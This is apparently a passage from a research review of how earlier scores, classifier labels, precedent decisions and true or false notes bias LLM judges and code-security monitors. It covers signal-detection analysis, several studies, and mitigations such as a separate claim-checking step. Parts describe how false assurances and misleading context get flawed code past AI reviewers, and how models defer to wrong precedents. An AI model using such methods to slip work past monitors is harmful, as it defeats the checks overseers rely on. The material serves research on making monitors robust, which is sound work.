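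The blind reviewer has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Since z(80%) is 0.842, d′ is 0.842 + 1.282, or about 2.12, and c is −(0.842 − 1.282)/2, or 0.22. When the reviewer sees the flag, the hit rate rises to 90% and the false-alarm rate to 55%. Since z(55%) is 0.126, d′ falls to 1.282 − 0.126, or about 1.16, and c falls to −(1.282 + 0.126)/2, or −0.70.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
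|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Blind, with a lower criterion | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Sees the flag | 90% | 55% | 1.16 | −0.70 |

The reviewer reads the actions as well as before, even though d′ falls. It forms the same opinion of each action and then reverses half of its clearances at random. Because d′ is calculated only from the final verdicts, it can't distinguish these reversals from a poorer reading of the actions.

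Measuring the criterion can reveal an influence that accuracy doesn't show. In one experiment by Barragan and colleagues, 162 people compared a masked face with an unmasked one. They were right 69% of the time when the algorithm's decision was "same person" and 68% of the time when it was "different people", and d′ was similar too, at 0.97 and 0.94. But their criterion for declaring a match was lower after "same person" (0.08) than after "different people" (0.24). The "same person" decision made people readier to declare a match, which produced more correct matches and more wrong ones.

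Accuracy can also fall mainly because the criterion moves. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements, using customer reviews that exposed any error. The models' accuracy dropped from 80% to 70% when the recommendation came with a detailed account of the checks the assistant had supposedly made. False alarms rose from 39% to 60%, the criterion (c) went from −0.94 to −1.59, and sensitivity (d′) rose from 2.42 to 2.66. Chen and colleagues attribute the whole loss to the change in criterion.

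That conclusion depends on very few cases. Without the account, the models missed about 4 of 285 errors, and with it they missed none. A hit rate of 100% has no finite z-score, so researchers usually add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of items before calculating the rate, as Chen and colleagues did. If the models had also missed four errors with the account, d′ would have dropped to about 1.90. Measuring sensitivity requires errors that the judge sometimes misses.

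The theory also assumes that a judge's readiness to flag can change without affecting d′. *Represented but misread* found this to be roughly true of language models. In the 14 comparisons where no rate was close to 0% or 100%, the criterion shifted reliably every time and d′ did so in three.

### Comparing the two directions

Liu and Gao designed a measure for signals that can be false in either direction. They used pairs of real functions from before and after a security fix, along with notes from a program that lists which checks protect each risky operation. Each model audited the same functions more than once, with only the notes changed. One set of notes was true and covered the operations that the fix affected. The other set was false: for flawed functions it contained a fabricated assurance that a missing check existed, and for fixed functions a fabricated alarm that an existing check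 was missing. The measure is the difference between two shifts:

assurance shift = P(safe verdict | false assurance) − P(safe verdict | true notes), for flawed functions

alarm shift = P(unsafe verdict | false alarm) − P(unsafe verdict | true notes), for fixed functions

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

True notes are a better baseline here than no notes, because any note directs attention to a particular operation. Comparing true and false notes about the same operations largely cancels that effect. A positive asymmetry means that false assurances move verdicts toward what they claim more than false alarms do. This could happen because false assurances are persuasive or because false alarms move verdicts in the opposite direction, so studies should also report the two shifts separately.

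Tracking direction is useful because raw accuracy is a poor guide to deference when a model already flags nearly everything. If a model flags 95% of both flawed and fixed functions, false alarms can lower its accuracy on fixed functions by at most 5 percentage points, even if it follows every alarm. Its detection of flawed functions can also look robust simply because it flags so much. One monitor in the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues caught 97% of faulty solutions but flagged 94.5% of all solutions, and was barely better than chance at telling faulty solutions from correct ones.

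The asymmetry measure does not fully solve this problem. If a model always gives a verdict, the assurance shift is its loss of accuracy on flawed functions, and the alarm shift is its loss on fixed ones. Both shifts depend on how often the model flags functions without a signal. For the model that flags 95% of all functions, moving the log odds one unit towards "safe" changes 7.5% of verdicts, while moving them one unit towards "unsafe" changes only 3.1%. The asymmetry is then positive even though the model gives both signals the same weight. Liu and Gao acknowledge that a model's tendency to favour one verdict affects the size of their measure, but this tendency can't explain all of their result, since false alarms on average moved verdicts towards "safe".

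### Statistical traps

Asking a model about the same item many times gives a precise estimate for that item but little information about others. Kapetanovic and colleagues made 192,000 calls, but on only 20 texts. If the effect of a signal varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the average over 20 texts is about 0.056, however many calls the researcher makes. Treating 400 calls on each text as 8,000 separate items would give a standard error of 0.003, which is twenty times too small.

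The remedy is to resample items. The researcher draws 20 texts at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, keeps all the calls for each text drawn, and recalculates the effect. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval. Related items also need to stay together. Yeadon and colleagues resampled questions because three solutions to the same question share its difficulties. The interval applies only to the models tested, because researchers choose them by hand.

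Testing on borderline items overstates the effect of a signal. Huang and Zhang asked each model for its moral verdict 21 times before adding any objection, and called an item borderline if at least four answers went against the majority. A mildly worded opposing opinion changed verdicts about 40 percentage points more often on these items than on clear items, where all 21 answers agreed. For one model, the effect was 92 points on ten borderline items and 25.5 points over the whole set. But there were so many clear items that they accounted for about half of the total effect in the models whose verdicts changed most.

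People show a similar pattern. In the first study by Barragan and colleagues, masks made the faces harder to compare and raised the criterion shift caused by the algorithm's decision from 0.21 to 0.45. A second judge that receives only uncertain cases will therefore defer more than a test on ordinary traffic would suggest. The researcher should report the effect at each level of difficulty and weight the results by how often each level occurs in use.

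Scores near the end of a scale hide movement in one direction and can inflate it in the other. The texts that Kapetanovic and colleagues used were fairly good, so many blind grades were close to the maximum of 5 and had more room to fall than to rise. To check for this, they looked only at texts with average blind grades from 3.0 up to 4.5, and still found a drop. But every earlier score they showed was below 4, the threshold for acceptance, so their experiment could not test whether a high score would raise a grade.

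Flip rates also partly measure regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusual result to be followed by a more typical one. Suppose a monitor flags a safe command in 70% of blind runs but clears it in the one run the researcher records. If the researcher then adds a false alarm that has no effect, the monitor will still flag the command 70% of the time, and each flag will look like an error caused by the alarm. Liu and Gao dropped an analysis based on such flips after finding that harmless changes to the prompt caused about as many. When Huang and Zhang replayed verdicts that a model gave in only a minority of runs, most models abandoned them almost regardless of what the user said next.

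The researcher can reduce this problem by estimating the blind verdict from many runs and subtracting the flip rate under a neutral note. When there are three or more possible labels, flips to a wrong label that nobody suggested give another estimate of the noise.

The form of the question can also bias the verdict. Huang and Zhang asked both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable, and found that pressure from the user often made models more likely to answer "no" to either question. A monitor that is only asked "is this command safe?" could therefore seem more suspicious when it has only become more inclined to say "no". Asking whether the command is unsafe half the time exposes most of this bias. Averaging the two versions removes it completely only if neither version's rate is already close to 0% or 100%.

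## Earlier scores and decisions shown to an AI judge

When a check rejects AI-written work, the system often sends it back for revision and asks a language model to judge the new version. The judge's prompt may still include the earlier score. Kapetanovic and colleagues at the messaging company Infobip tested whether including the earlier score changes the new one.

### A random score presented as genuine

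Eight models graded 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. GPT-5.2 had written the texts to be competent but not exceptional, with five each for summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions. The models graded each text under three conditions: blind, with a note that it was a revision, and with that note plus an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers presented the earlier score as real but drew it at random from below the pass mark, so it held no information about the text. Each model graded each text 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures (settings that control how random a model's output is).

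| Model | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

These figures compare the full block of information with blind grading. The average score fell for every model, and Llama 3.1 8B's is the only fall that the choice of texts could explain. The two rises in pass rate are also within the margin of uncertainty. A small change in score can have a large effect on the pass rate when many texts are close to the pass mark. For example, Gemma's average fell by only 0.07, but it passed noticeably fewer texts.

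The effect was weakest on code review, where scores fell by 0.05 on average, compared with about 0.3 in the other three categories. Of the four categories, code review is the most similar to monitoring coding agents, but five texts are too few to show that such monitors are safe from the effect.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also looked at the probabilities that GPT-4.1 assigned to each possible first digit of its grade. For one piece of creative writing, it gave "5" a probability of 93% when it saw no earlier score. With an earlier score in the prompt, almost all the probability moved to "4", whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. This suggests that the presence of a score can matter more than its size. On one of the summaries, however, GPT-4.1's grade rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker version of the first pattern, and the score had little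 effect on the two larger Llama models.

The sizes in the table are a poor guide to current models, because all eight models are now old. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and GPT-4.1, which the researchers used for all the remaining tests, came out in April 2025.

### Repeating a classifier's mistakes

The second part of the study used 441 real messages from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each message as compliant, "drifting" or prohibited. An older classifier had classified 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly. GPT-4.1 then judged all 441.

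The classifier mislabeled 222 messages. GPT-4.1 labeled 48 of them (21.6%) correctly when it wasn't shown the classifier's label, but only 25 (11.3%) when the label was in the prompt. Including the label also raised the rate at which GPT-4.1 repeated the classifier's exact mistake from 66% to 82%. A note saying that the message was a revision, without giving the label, made almost no difference.

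For the other 219 messages, the researchers replaced the classifier's correct label with a false one. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76% to 68%, and about 10% of its correct blind verdicts changed to the false label (the induced-error rate given earlier).

The researchers then tried adding an instruction to the prompt, either to analyse the item step by step before judging it or to ignore earlier scores and revision details.

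| Test of GPT-4.1 | No extra instruction | Step by step | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One summary: change in score from blind | −0.43 | −0.63 | −0.46 |
| Classifier's errors corrected: blind, then with its label | 21.6%, 11.3% | 36.9%, 22.5% | 29.7%, 22.5% |
| Accuracy on the other messages: blind, then with a false label | 76.3%, 68.5% | 68.0%, 62.6% | 74.4%, 74.4% |
| Correct blind verdicts changed to the false label | 10.2% | 13.4% | 4.3% |

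The warning worked best on messages the classifier had got right, where false labels no longer reduced accuracy overall, but on the classifier's errors the label still reduced corrections by about a quarter. On the summary, the warning meant that GPT-4.1's grade no longer depended on how high the earlier score was, but seeing a score still lowered the grade by as much as before. A researcher who compared only high and low earlier scores, without a blind condition, would have wrongly concluded that the warning had solved the problem.

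Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4.1 correct more of the classifier's errors, whether or not it saw the label, but made it less accurate on the messages the classifier had got right. It also increased the drop in the summary's grade. Neither instruction is a general remedy, and the evidence for both comes from one model, one summary and one company's messages.

### Past decisions on similar cases

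A judge can also see earlier decisions when it judges a new item, because some systems look up similar past cases and add them to the prompt as a guide. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on refunds, insurance claims and similar requests in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*.

In one of the researchers' examples, a customer asks the online games shop Steam to refund a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, because an update removed its advertised online co-op mode. Steam's policy, as they paraphrase it, guarantees a refund for a game bought within the past 14 days and played for less than two hours, and leaves other requests to Steam's discretion. When shown no past cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in one of six tries.

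The researchers then added three past cases with the same complaint but a weaker claim. One customer wanted a refund for in-game currency, which the policy excludes. Another had been banned for cheating, and a third had bought the game 200 days earlier and played for 120 hours. When the researchers marked all three cases as denied, DeepSeek approved the new request in none of six tries. When they marked them as approved, it approved the request every time, and one of its explanations cited "similar past cases". When they kept the facts but removed the decisions, it again never approved the request.

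They repeated the experiment on 65 requests under nine real policies and 34 under the policies of six invented organisations. All were borderline, meaning that DeepSeek had approved them in some blind tries and denied them in others. Under the real policies, changing the past decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 42 percentage points for DeepSeek and 33 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Under the invented policies, it rose by 54 points for DeepSeek and 31 for both Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. These are all 2026 models, so newer models are still influenced by earlier decisions. The effect was also not limited to close calls, since Luna's approval rate still rose by 27 points on the 45 real-policy requests that it had decided the same way in all six blind tries.

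The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. Each request also had a second set of past cases, whose facts justified approval. In the Steam example, these customers had played the same game for between 40 minutes and an hour and a half. The table gives DeepSeek's approval rates for new requests under the real policies:

| Decisions shown with the past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
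|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44% | 74% |
| None | 33% | 59% |
| Deny | 6% | 29% |

Without past cases, the approval rate was 55%. Past cases that deserved approval lowered it, perhaps because three hours of play looks excessive next to three customers who stayed under the limit. When the past decisions were correct, the effects of the cases and the decisions partly cancelled, and the approval rates for the two sets differed by 15 points (44% and 29%). When the decisions were wrong, the effects added up, and the rates differed by 68 points (74% and 6%). Errors in the records can therefore do much more harm than the influence of correct records would suggest.

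The facts might have helped the model notice real weaknesses in a request. To check, three people judged 40 of the requests using only the written policy. Strong past cases lowered the model's approval by about 25 points on requests these people would approve and 23 points on requests they would deny, so the effect was not simply a correction towards the right answer.

Past decisions mattered most when the past cases were near-copies of the request being judged. When Yao and colleagues used such cases, changing the decisions moved DeepSeek's approval rate by 43 points. In the same run, the change was only 9 points when the cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. The effect of the facts fell much less, from 29 points to 22. A monitor that looks up earlier verdicts on almost identical commands would therefore be more exposed to mistakes in those verdicts than one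 that is shown only loosely related examples.

In a test on the invented policies, letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced the effect of past decisions from 55 points to 38. But reasoning also cut its approval rate from 54% to 25% when it was shown no past cases, so the effect may have shrunk partly because reasoning made it stricter in general.

Yao and colleagues also tested a way to guard against wrong records. A model decided each past case again from its facts, and the new decision replaced the stored one before the case was shown. The researchers reversed a quarter of the stored decisions at random and aimed to cut the resulting shift by at least 70%. The four versions they tried cut it by an estimated 31% to 50%, but no reduction was clearly different from zero.

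That measure also counted shifts caused by the checking model's own mistakes. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers measured only how far decisions moved toward the reversed records. The shift was 18 points with the stored decisions and between −2 and 6 with the new ones. When they reversed the records that the system was most likely to retrieve, the shift was 40 points with the stored decisions and 5 to 10 with the new ones.

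Hiding the past decisions worked about as well against random errors, leaving a shift of 3 points, but it left a shift of 17 points when the errors were in the cases retrieved most often. This is probably because the facts alone moved decisions in the same direction as the false records. A case wrongly stored as approved has facts that justify denial, and those facts make the new request look better.

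### A model's own earlier verdicts

Sometimes the earlier decision is the judge's own. In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini decide from titles and abstracts which papers belonged in reviews of medical research. When its answer sounded unsure, they gave it the paper again with a separate classifier's output and asked it to reconsider. They did this for 22% of papers, and the model never changed its decision.

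The researchers suggest that the model was anchored to its first answer. But their published follow-up prompt includes the model's earlier confidence but not its decision, so the model may have reread the abstract and reached the same conclusion. The reported accuracy also differs between the two-pass and one-pass runs, which is hard to reconcile with a second pass that changed nothing.

A more direct test shows a model its first answer in some trials and hides it in others. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) did this with models that received advice before answering again. The models changed their answers 33% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 17% of the time when it was shown. They changed a shown answer more often when it was wrong, so they were not just copying it.

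Some systems save money by judging many items in one conversation, so a model can also see its verdicts on other items. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals. Each question followed 5 to 50 similar questions with their answers, which were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. In 15% of comparisons, the model's most common answer differed from the one it gave blind, without seeing earlier answers. The shift was about twice as large on items where its blind answers had varied most, and five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty.

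The direction of the shift is less clear. Temkit describes it as a drift towards the tone of the earlier answers, and towards "no" overall. However, by the paper's formula, models said "no" about 11 percentage points less often after mostly negative answers, and "yes" about 5 points more often after mostly positive ones. The paper's examples fit the formula. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five forum comments in all ten blind tries, then accepted them in all ten after a mostly negative history. On this reading, a monitor that has just rejected several items would be more lenient with the next one. That would resemble Yao and colleagues' finding that the facts of weak past cases made a new request look stronger.

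### How anchoring arises inside a model

Researchers have begun to trace how an irrelevant number, called an anchor, affects a model's answer. In one method, activation patching, they run a model on a prompt with the anchor and a matching prompt without it, then copy internal activations from one run into the other to find out which ones change the answer. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* and found that the activations for the anchor mattered only in the layers before the middle of the network.

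The layers through which an earlier number affects a model's answer seem to differ between models. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) preceded each of 100 factual questions with a sentence about a slot machine showing a number. In the control prompts, a string of Xs replaced the number. They ranked the connections inside four models by how much each contributed to the number's effect. The important connections were mostly in the earlier layers of the Llama models, but in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models.

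Low and high numbers worked through mostly the same connections. Around two thirds of the top 5% for one were also in the top 5% for the other, so a single intervention might reduce anchoring in both directions. However, that intervention might stop working after further training. In the basic Qwen model, the top 5% of its own connections accounted for 92% of the effect of low numbers, while the top 5% identified in the version trained to follow instructions accounted for only 29%. Developers who found a way to block anchoring inside a monitor would need to retest it after each update.

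Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measured an anchor's influence on six small, older models in two ways. The first was the shift in the model's probabilities, which usually moved towards higher answers when the anchor was higher. The second was an estimate of the anchor's own contribution, made by removing parts of the prompt in every combination. The two measures did not always agree, so estimating how much a score in the prompt contributed cannot replace comparing the verdicts with and without it.

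### When following an earlier score is a mistake

In the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, nothing available to the judges showed that the earlier scores were random, so lowering their grades may have been reasonable. The researchers accept this and present their result as a failure of independence rather than proof that models knowingly follow random numbers.

The shifts were not especially large for a score that might be genuine. On the summary used to test the warnings, GPT-4.1's average grade was 4.25 when blind and 3.82 after it saw earlier scores that averaged 2.48. Its weight of advice was therefore about 0.24, well below the 0.5 that would be appropriate for two equally accurate judges with unrelated errors. But the prompt described the text as a revision, so the earlier score applied to a previous version and should have counted for less. And if GPT-4.1 had been weighing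 the score as evidence, an earlier score of 1.0 should have affected its grade for the creative-writing piece more than a 3.9 did, but the first digit of its grade was the same in both cases.

In the compliance test, the classifier judged 219 of the 441 messages correctly, and GPT-4.1 judged 215 correctly without seeing the classifier's labels. Since they were about equally accurate, it made sense for GPT-4.1 to give the labels some weight as evidence. But the test showed it only wrong labels, so the results include the harm from wrong labels and none of the benefit from correct ones. Wrong labels prevented 23 corrections, and correct labels might have fixed more than 23 of GPT-4.1's errors on the 52 messages that only the classifier had judged correctly. Even so, if the second check is meant to find the classifier's mistakes, showing the label makes it half as useful.

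Genuine signals can improve a judge's accuracy. In a test by Yao and colleagues on 24 cases that needed one step of arithmetic, DeepSeek was right 80% of the time alone, 94% with correct past decisions and 81% with reversed ones. The difference between correct and reversed decisions was not statistically clear. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha found that showing their classifier's real output for every paper slightly improved the screening. GPT-5.4-mini disagreed with the classifier on 55% of papers, which they take as a sign that the model weighed the output rather than deferring to it. But it disagreed almost as often (52.5%) in the two-pass run, where it judged most papers without seeing the classifier's output, so the output may have had little influence.

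Past decisions are a special case because an organisation may want to treat similar requests alike, even where its rules leave room for discretion. That does not justify what DeepSeek did with the Steam request. It was told to apply the written criteria to the facts of the request, and one of the past cases marked as approved was a refund for in-game currency, which those criteria rule out. Even if Steam had paid that refund, it would have broken its own policy, and the decision would be a poor reason to approve another request.

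## Claims that the work is safe or faulty

An earlier score, or a decision about a similar case, gives a judge little information about the item's contents. Other upstream signals are claims about the item, such as that a senior engineer wrote the code, that a scan found it safe, or that line 12 checks the input. A judge can compare the claim about line 12 with the code, so researchers can test whether the judge makes that comparison.

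Most of this research uses security audits, in which a model reads code and decides whether it has a vulnerability, a flaw an attacker could exploit. Public databases hold versions of thousands of functions (self-contained pieces of a program) from before and after a security fix. A good monitor should flag the vulnerable version and clear the fixed one, although the two often differ by only a few lines.

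### Who wrote it, and what a scan found

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight models to judge 435 vulnerable functions in C and C++ and their 435 fixed versions, along with 2,212 vulnerable functions in Java and Python. The code stayed the same, and only the text that introduced it changed. Each kind of cue had a reassuring and an alarming version:

- Author: a principal security engineer who had worked at Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability hunters, or a newly hired junior developer.
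- Task: a reminder that recognising safe code prevents needless delays, or that missing a vulnerability can lead to a security breach.
- Earlier verdict: a note that an automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE", or "VULNERABLE".

The table gives the percentage-point difference between the shares of C and C++ functions each model flagged with the alarming version and with the reassuring one. The first number is for vulnerable functions and the second for fixed ones.

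| Model | Author | Task | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +13 / +13 | +36 / +31 | +9 / +9 |
| Llama 3.3 | +18 / +18 | +35 / +37 | +41 / +45 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +17 / +16 | +20 / +23 | +25 / +20 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +22 / +23 | +26 / +30 | +28 / +24 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +24 / +25 | +30 / +27 | −9 / −14 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4 / −6 | +21 / +22 | −9 / −11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 / −2 | +14 / +19 | +28 / +32 |
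| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 / +3 | +20 / +21 | +4 / +5 |

The researchers also tried a second wording of each cue. Averaged over models, languages and wordings, the gap in detection, as a percentage of the detection rate without any cue, was 33% for the task cue, 24% for the earlier-verdict cue and 18% for the author cue.

In most cells the two numbers are close. Across all the C and C++ comparisons, when the share of vulnerable functions flagged rose by one percentage point, the share of fixed functions flagged also rose by about one point. The cues therefore mainly changed how readily the models flagged code and had little effect on how well they told the two versions apart. After "SAFE", Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 61% of vulnerable functions and 51% of fixed ones. After "VULNERABLE", it flagged 89% and 84%. By the formulas given earlier, its criterion (c) dropped from −0.16 to −1.11 while its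 sensitivity (d′) stayed at about 0.25.

A d′ of 0.25 is very low, and the other models did little better. Half of the functions in the set were vulnerable, and without any cue, 49% to 54% of the functions each model flagged were vulnerable. None of these models was good at telling vulnerable code from fixed code, so the experiment can't show whether such cues would impair a monitor that is good at it.

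Some models reacted in the opposite direction. GPT-5.2 flagged fewer functions after "VULNERABLE" than after "SAFE", almost entirely because "VULNERABLE" made it flag fewer than it did with no verdict. Mistral Small 3 also reversed, but only with that wording. When the text instead said that the code had passed or not passed its security checks, Mistral's detection rate moved by 22 points in the usual direction. Claude's overall detection rate barely changed with the supposed author because two effects nearly cancelled out. It missed 12 vulnerable functions only when the code was attributed to the expert, and 15 others only when it was attributed to the junior developer. Shahriar and colleagues have no explanation for the reversals, so a designer who adds a cue to a prompt can't safely assume which way it will shift the verdicts.

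Earlier verdicts also changed detection more for some types of flaw than for others. The average change was about 17 points for flaws that a model can only find by following the program's state, such as a division by zero, and about 10 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice. This fits the evidence that signals have the most influence on borderline items.

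Shahriar and colleagues treat the extra flags on fixed functions as evidence of bias, because reading sound code more closely should not turn up flaws. However, a judge who followed Bayes' rule would also flag more of both fixed and vulnerable functions after hearing that a reliable scan had flagged them. The models' stated reasons are better evidence of deference. GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions only when an expert was the supposed author. It identified the real flaw in two, was partly right about two more, and gave a wrong reason for the other five. The statements about the task had the largest effect. They contained no information about the code, but a model could reasonably take them as instructions about which mistake to avoid.

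### True and false notes about the same line

The word "SAFE" alone gives a model nothing to check. Liu and Gao used notes specific enough to compare with the code. For each risky operation, their analysis program listed the conditions certain to hold at that point and any missing protection.

One of Liu and Gao's pairs comes from GPAC, an open-source toolkit for video and audio. The function reads a number called pps_id and uses it to pick a slot in a table. The vulnerable version rejects numbers above 255 but not negative ones, so −1 passes the check and the program reaches outside the table. The fixed version adds a test for negative numbers to line 11. *CVE-2021-30022*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a bug of this kind in GPAC that crashes the software.

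There were six conditions in the experiment. For this pair, they amount to the following:

| Condition | Vulnerable version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | Code only | Code only |
| All true notes | Notes on up to twelve operations | Notes on up to twelve operations |
| True notes near the fix | pps_id is at most 255, but nothing rules out a negative number | pps_id is between 0 and 255 |
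| True notes elsewhere | Warnings about other operations | Warnings about other operations |
| False assurance | Line 12 rules out negative numbers | Not used |
| False alarm | Not used | Nothing rules out a negative number |

Line 12 contains only a command that ends the function, so a model that read that line could see that the assurance was false. To make a false alarm, Liu and Gao took the true warning from the vulnerable version, attached it to the fixed one, and deleted the notes that contradicted it.

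The whole study covered 916 pairs in four separate sets, eleven model configurations from four developers, and 16,572 audits. On the main set of 187 pairs, showing all the true notes raised accuracy by 2 percentage points in the two configurations that Liu and Gao tested this way, which is within the margin of error. Showing only the notes near the fix raised it by 4 to 6 points, which could also be chance. The notes may have contained little that the models couldn't work out without them. In a preliminary test on short Python programs, all 337 statements that one of the same models made about the programs' structure were correct.

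False notes had a clearer effect, and it depended on their direction. The table compares them with true notes about the same operations.

| Configuration | Vulnerable functions found: true notes, then false assurance | Fixed functions cleared: true notes, then false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | 75%, 64% | 67%, 79% |
| DeepSeek-flash, with reasoning | 87%, 90% | 37%, 55% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97%, 83% | 29%, 32% |
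| Qwen-plus | 88%, 87% | 31%, 39% |

With false assurances, DeepSeek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had found with true notes, and found one that it had missed with true notes. DeepSeek-v4-pro had a similar drop, but it was measured on only 29 functions and could be due to chance. False alarms did not harm any of the four configurations, and the first two in the table cleared significantly more fixed functions with false alarms than with true notes.

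Liu and Gao devised their measure of asymmetry (the shift caused by false assurances minus the shift caused by false alarms) after seeing these results. They then fixed their hypothesis and analysis in writing before testing seven new models. The mean asymmetry was +0.16 (95% confidence interval +0.10 to +0.24). On average, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe", and false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable".

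GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 each found 19 percentage points fewer of the vulnerable functions with false assurances than with true notes, and two of the new Qwen models found 13 and 14 points fewer. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. Kimi K2.6 was the only new model without this asymmetry between false assurances and false alarms. It flagged 79% of functions even with true notes and hardly reacted to either kind of false note.

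### Why assurances mislead more than alarms

The models' written answers suggest an explanation. After a false alarm, they typically went to the line in question, found the supposedly missing check, and dismissed the warning. After a false assurance, they more often repeated it as fact and moved on to other operations. DeepSeek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms and 28% of the false assurances. Qwen-plus disputed false assurances more often than false alarms (45% against 36%), and false assurances did not mislead it on this set. It reached the right verdict in 35 of the 37 cases where it disputed a false assurance.

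False assurances might also be harder to disprove, because the model has to establish that a check is missing, whereas it can refute a false alarm by finding one that exists. Liu and Gao tested this by asking DeepSeek-chat to verify each claim separately, without auditing the function. It refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms, so most of the gap seems to come from whether the model verifies a claim at all. Difficulty may still explain part of the gap, since DeepSeek-chat refuted every false claim in 48 of the 57 fixed functions but in only 36 of the 57 vulnerable ones.

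In the same test, DeepSeek-chat also rejected 45% of the true warnings, compared with 2% of the true guarantees. It may therefore have cleared more fixed functions partly because it discounts warnings in general, and a monitor that does this could dismiss true warnings. In the full audits, though, true notes near the flaw did not make DeepSeek-chat miss more vulnerable functions.

The asymmetry may depend on the task. A missing check in a short function is something definite to look for. The label "VULNERABLE" in the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues did not identify a specific line, so the models had nothing particular to look for, and most of them flagged more of the fixed functions when they saw the label. *Grounded but Not Immune* found the opposite asymmetry, which also suggests that the direction varies with the task.

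### Getting a model to check the claims

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes to DeepSeek-chat, looking for one that would make it check assurances as well as alarms. The table shows how each changed the share of vulnerable functions the model found when the notes contained false assurances.

| Change | Data | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to quote the code before relying on a note | Main set | +11 |
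| Guarantees reworded as claims to verify | Main set | +18 |
| The same rewording | New pairs | +8 |
| Text of each cited line printed beside the note | Main set | No clear effect |
| All guarantees removed | Main set | No clear effect |
| Separate check, refuted claims removed | Development set | +6 |
| Separate check, refuted claims shown | Development set | +13 |
| The same check | Test set | +12 |
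| Audit without notes first, then again with them | Development set | +5 |
| Audit without notes first, plus the separate check | Development set | +6 |

With reworded guarantees, detection rose from 64% to 82% on the main set and from 38% to 45% on new pairs. The smaller increase could be chance. Liu and Gao chose the best of four prompts using the same functions on which they measured its effect, which exaggerates the result. A developer who tries several warnings in a monitor's prompt and keeps the one that scores best will have the same problem.

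Printing the cited lines failed. The lines contradicted the false notes, but DeepSeek-chat did not use this evidence. Removing all guarantees worked no better, and it lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true, so accurate guarantees are useful even though false ones mislead.

The method that worked was a separate call before the audit, in which the model checks each note against the code, quotes the line that settles the matter, and marks the note as confirmed, refuted or unclear. The model then audits the function using the confirmed and unclear notes and a list of the claims that the code contradicts. On 300 pairs that Liu and Gao had not used before, this raised DeepSeek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. Qwen-plus's detection rose from 78% to 84% under false assurances and fell by 5 points with true notes, but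 neither change was statistically significant.

DeepSeek-chat gained about twice as much as it had lost to false assurances, which had lowered its score on the test set by only 6 points compared with true notes. The list of refuted claims probably also works as a hint. Telling a model that the code contradicts the claim "negative numbers are ruled out" shows it where to find the flaw. This would also explain why removing refuted claims helped less than listing them.

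A full set of true notes helped only when the reviewer audited the function before seeing any notes and then reconsidered, which raised accuracy by 5 points. When the assurances were false, this approach recovered less than the separate check did.

The separate check doubles the number of calls. The false claims in this study were also easy to refute, because the code that settled each one was always in the function. Real analysis tools also make guarantees that depend on code elsewhere in the program, which a model that sees only one function may be unable to verify. Still, the results support Liu and Gao's advice that a pipeline should check a tool's guarantees before its monitor relies on them, because the monitor is less likely to check guarantees than warnings.

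### Misleading claims with and without an effect

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes controlled tests that used misleading context to get flawed code past AI code reviewers. The tests also measured how six models reacted when the prompt stated whether a file had a given type of vulnerability. When the prompt said the vulnerability was absent, detection fell by 7 to 93 percentage points. The drop was smallest for Claude Opus 4.5 and largest for GPT-4o-mini, which went from flagging 240 of 247 vulnerable files to flagging 9. Saying the vulnerability was present changed little for most models, since they already flagged nearly everything.

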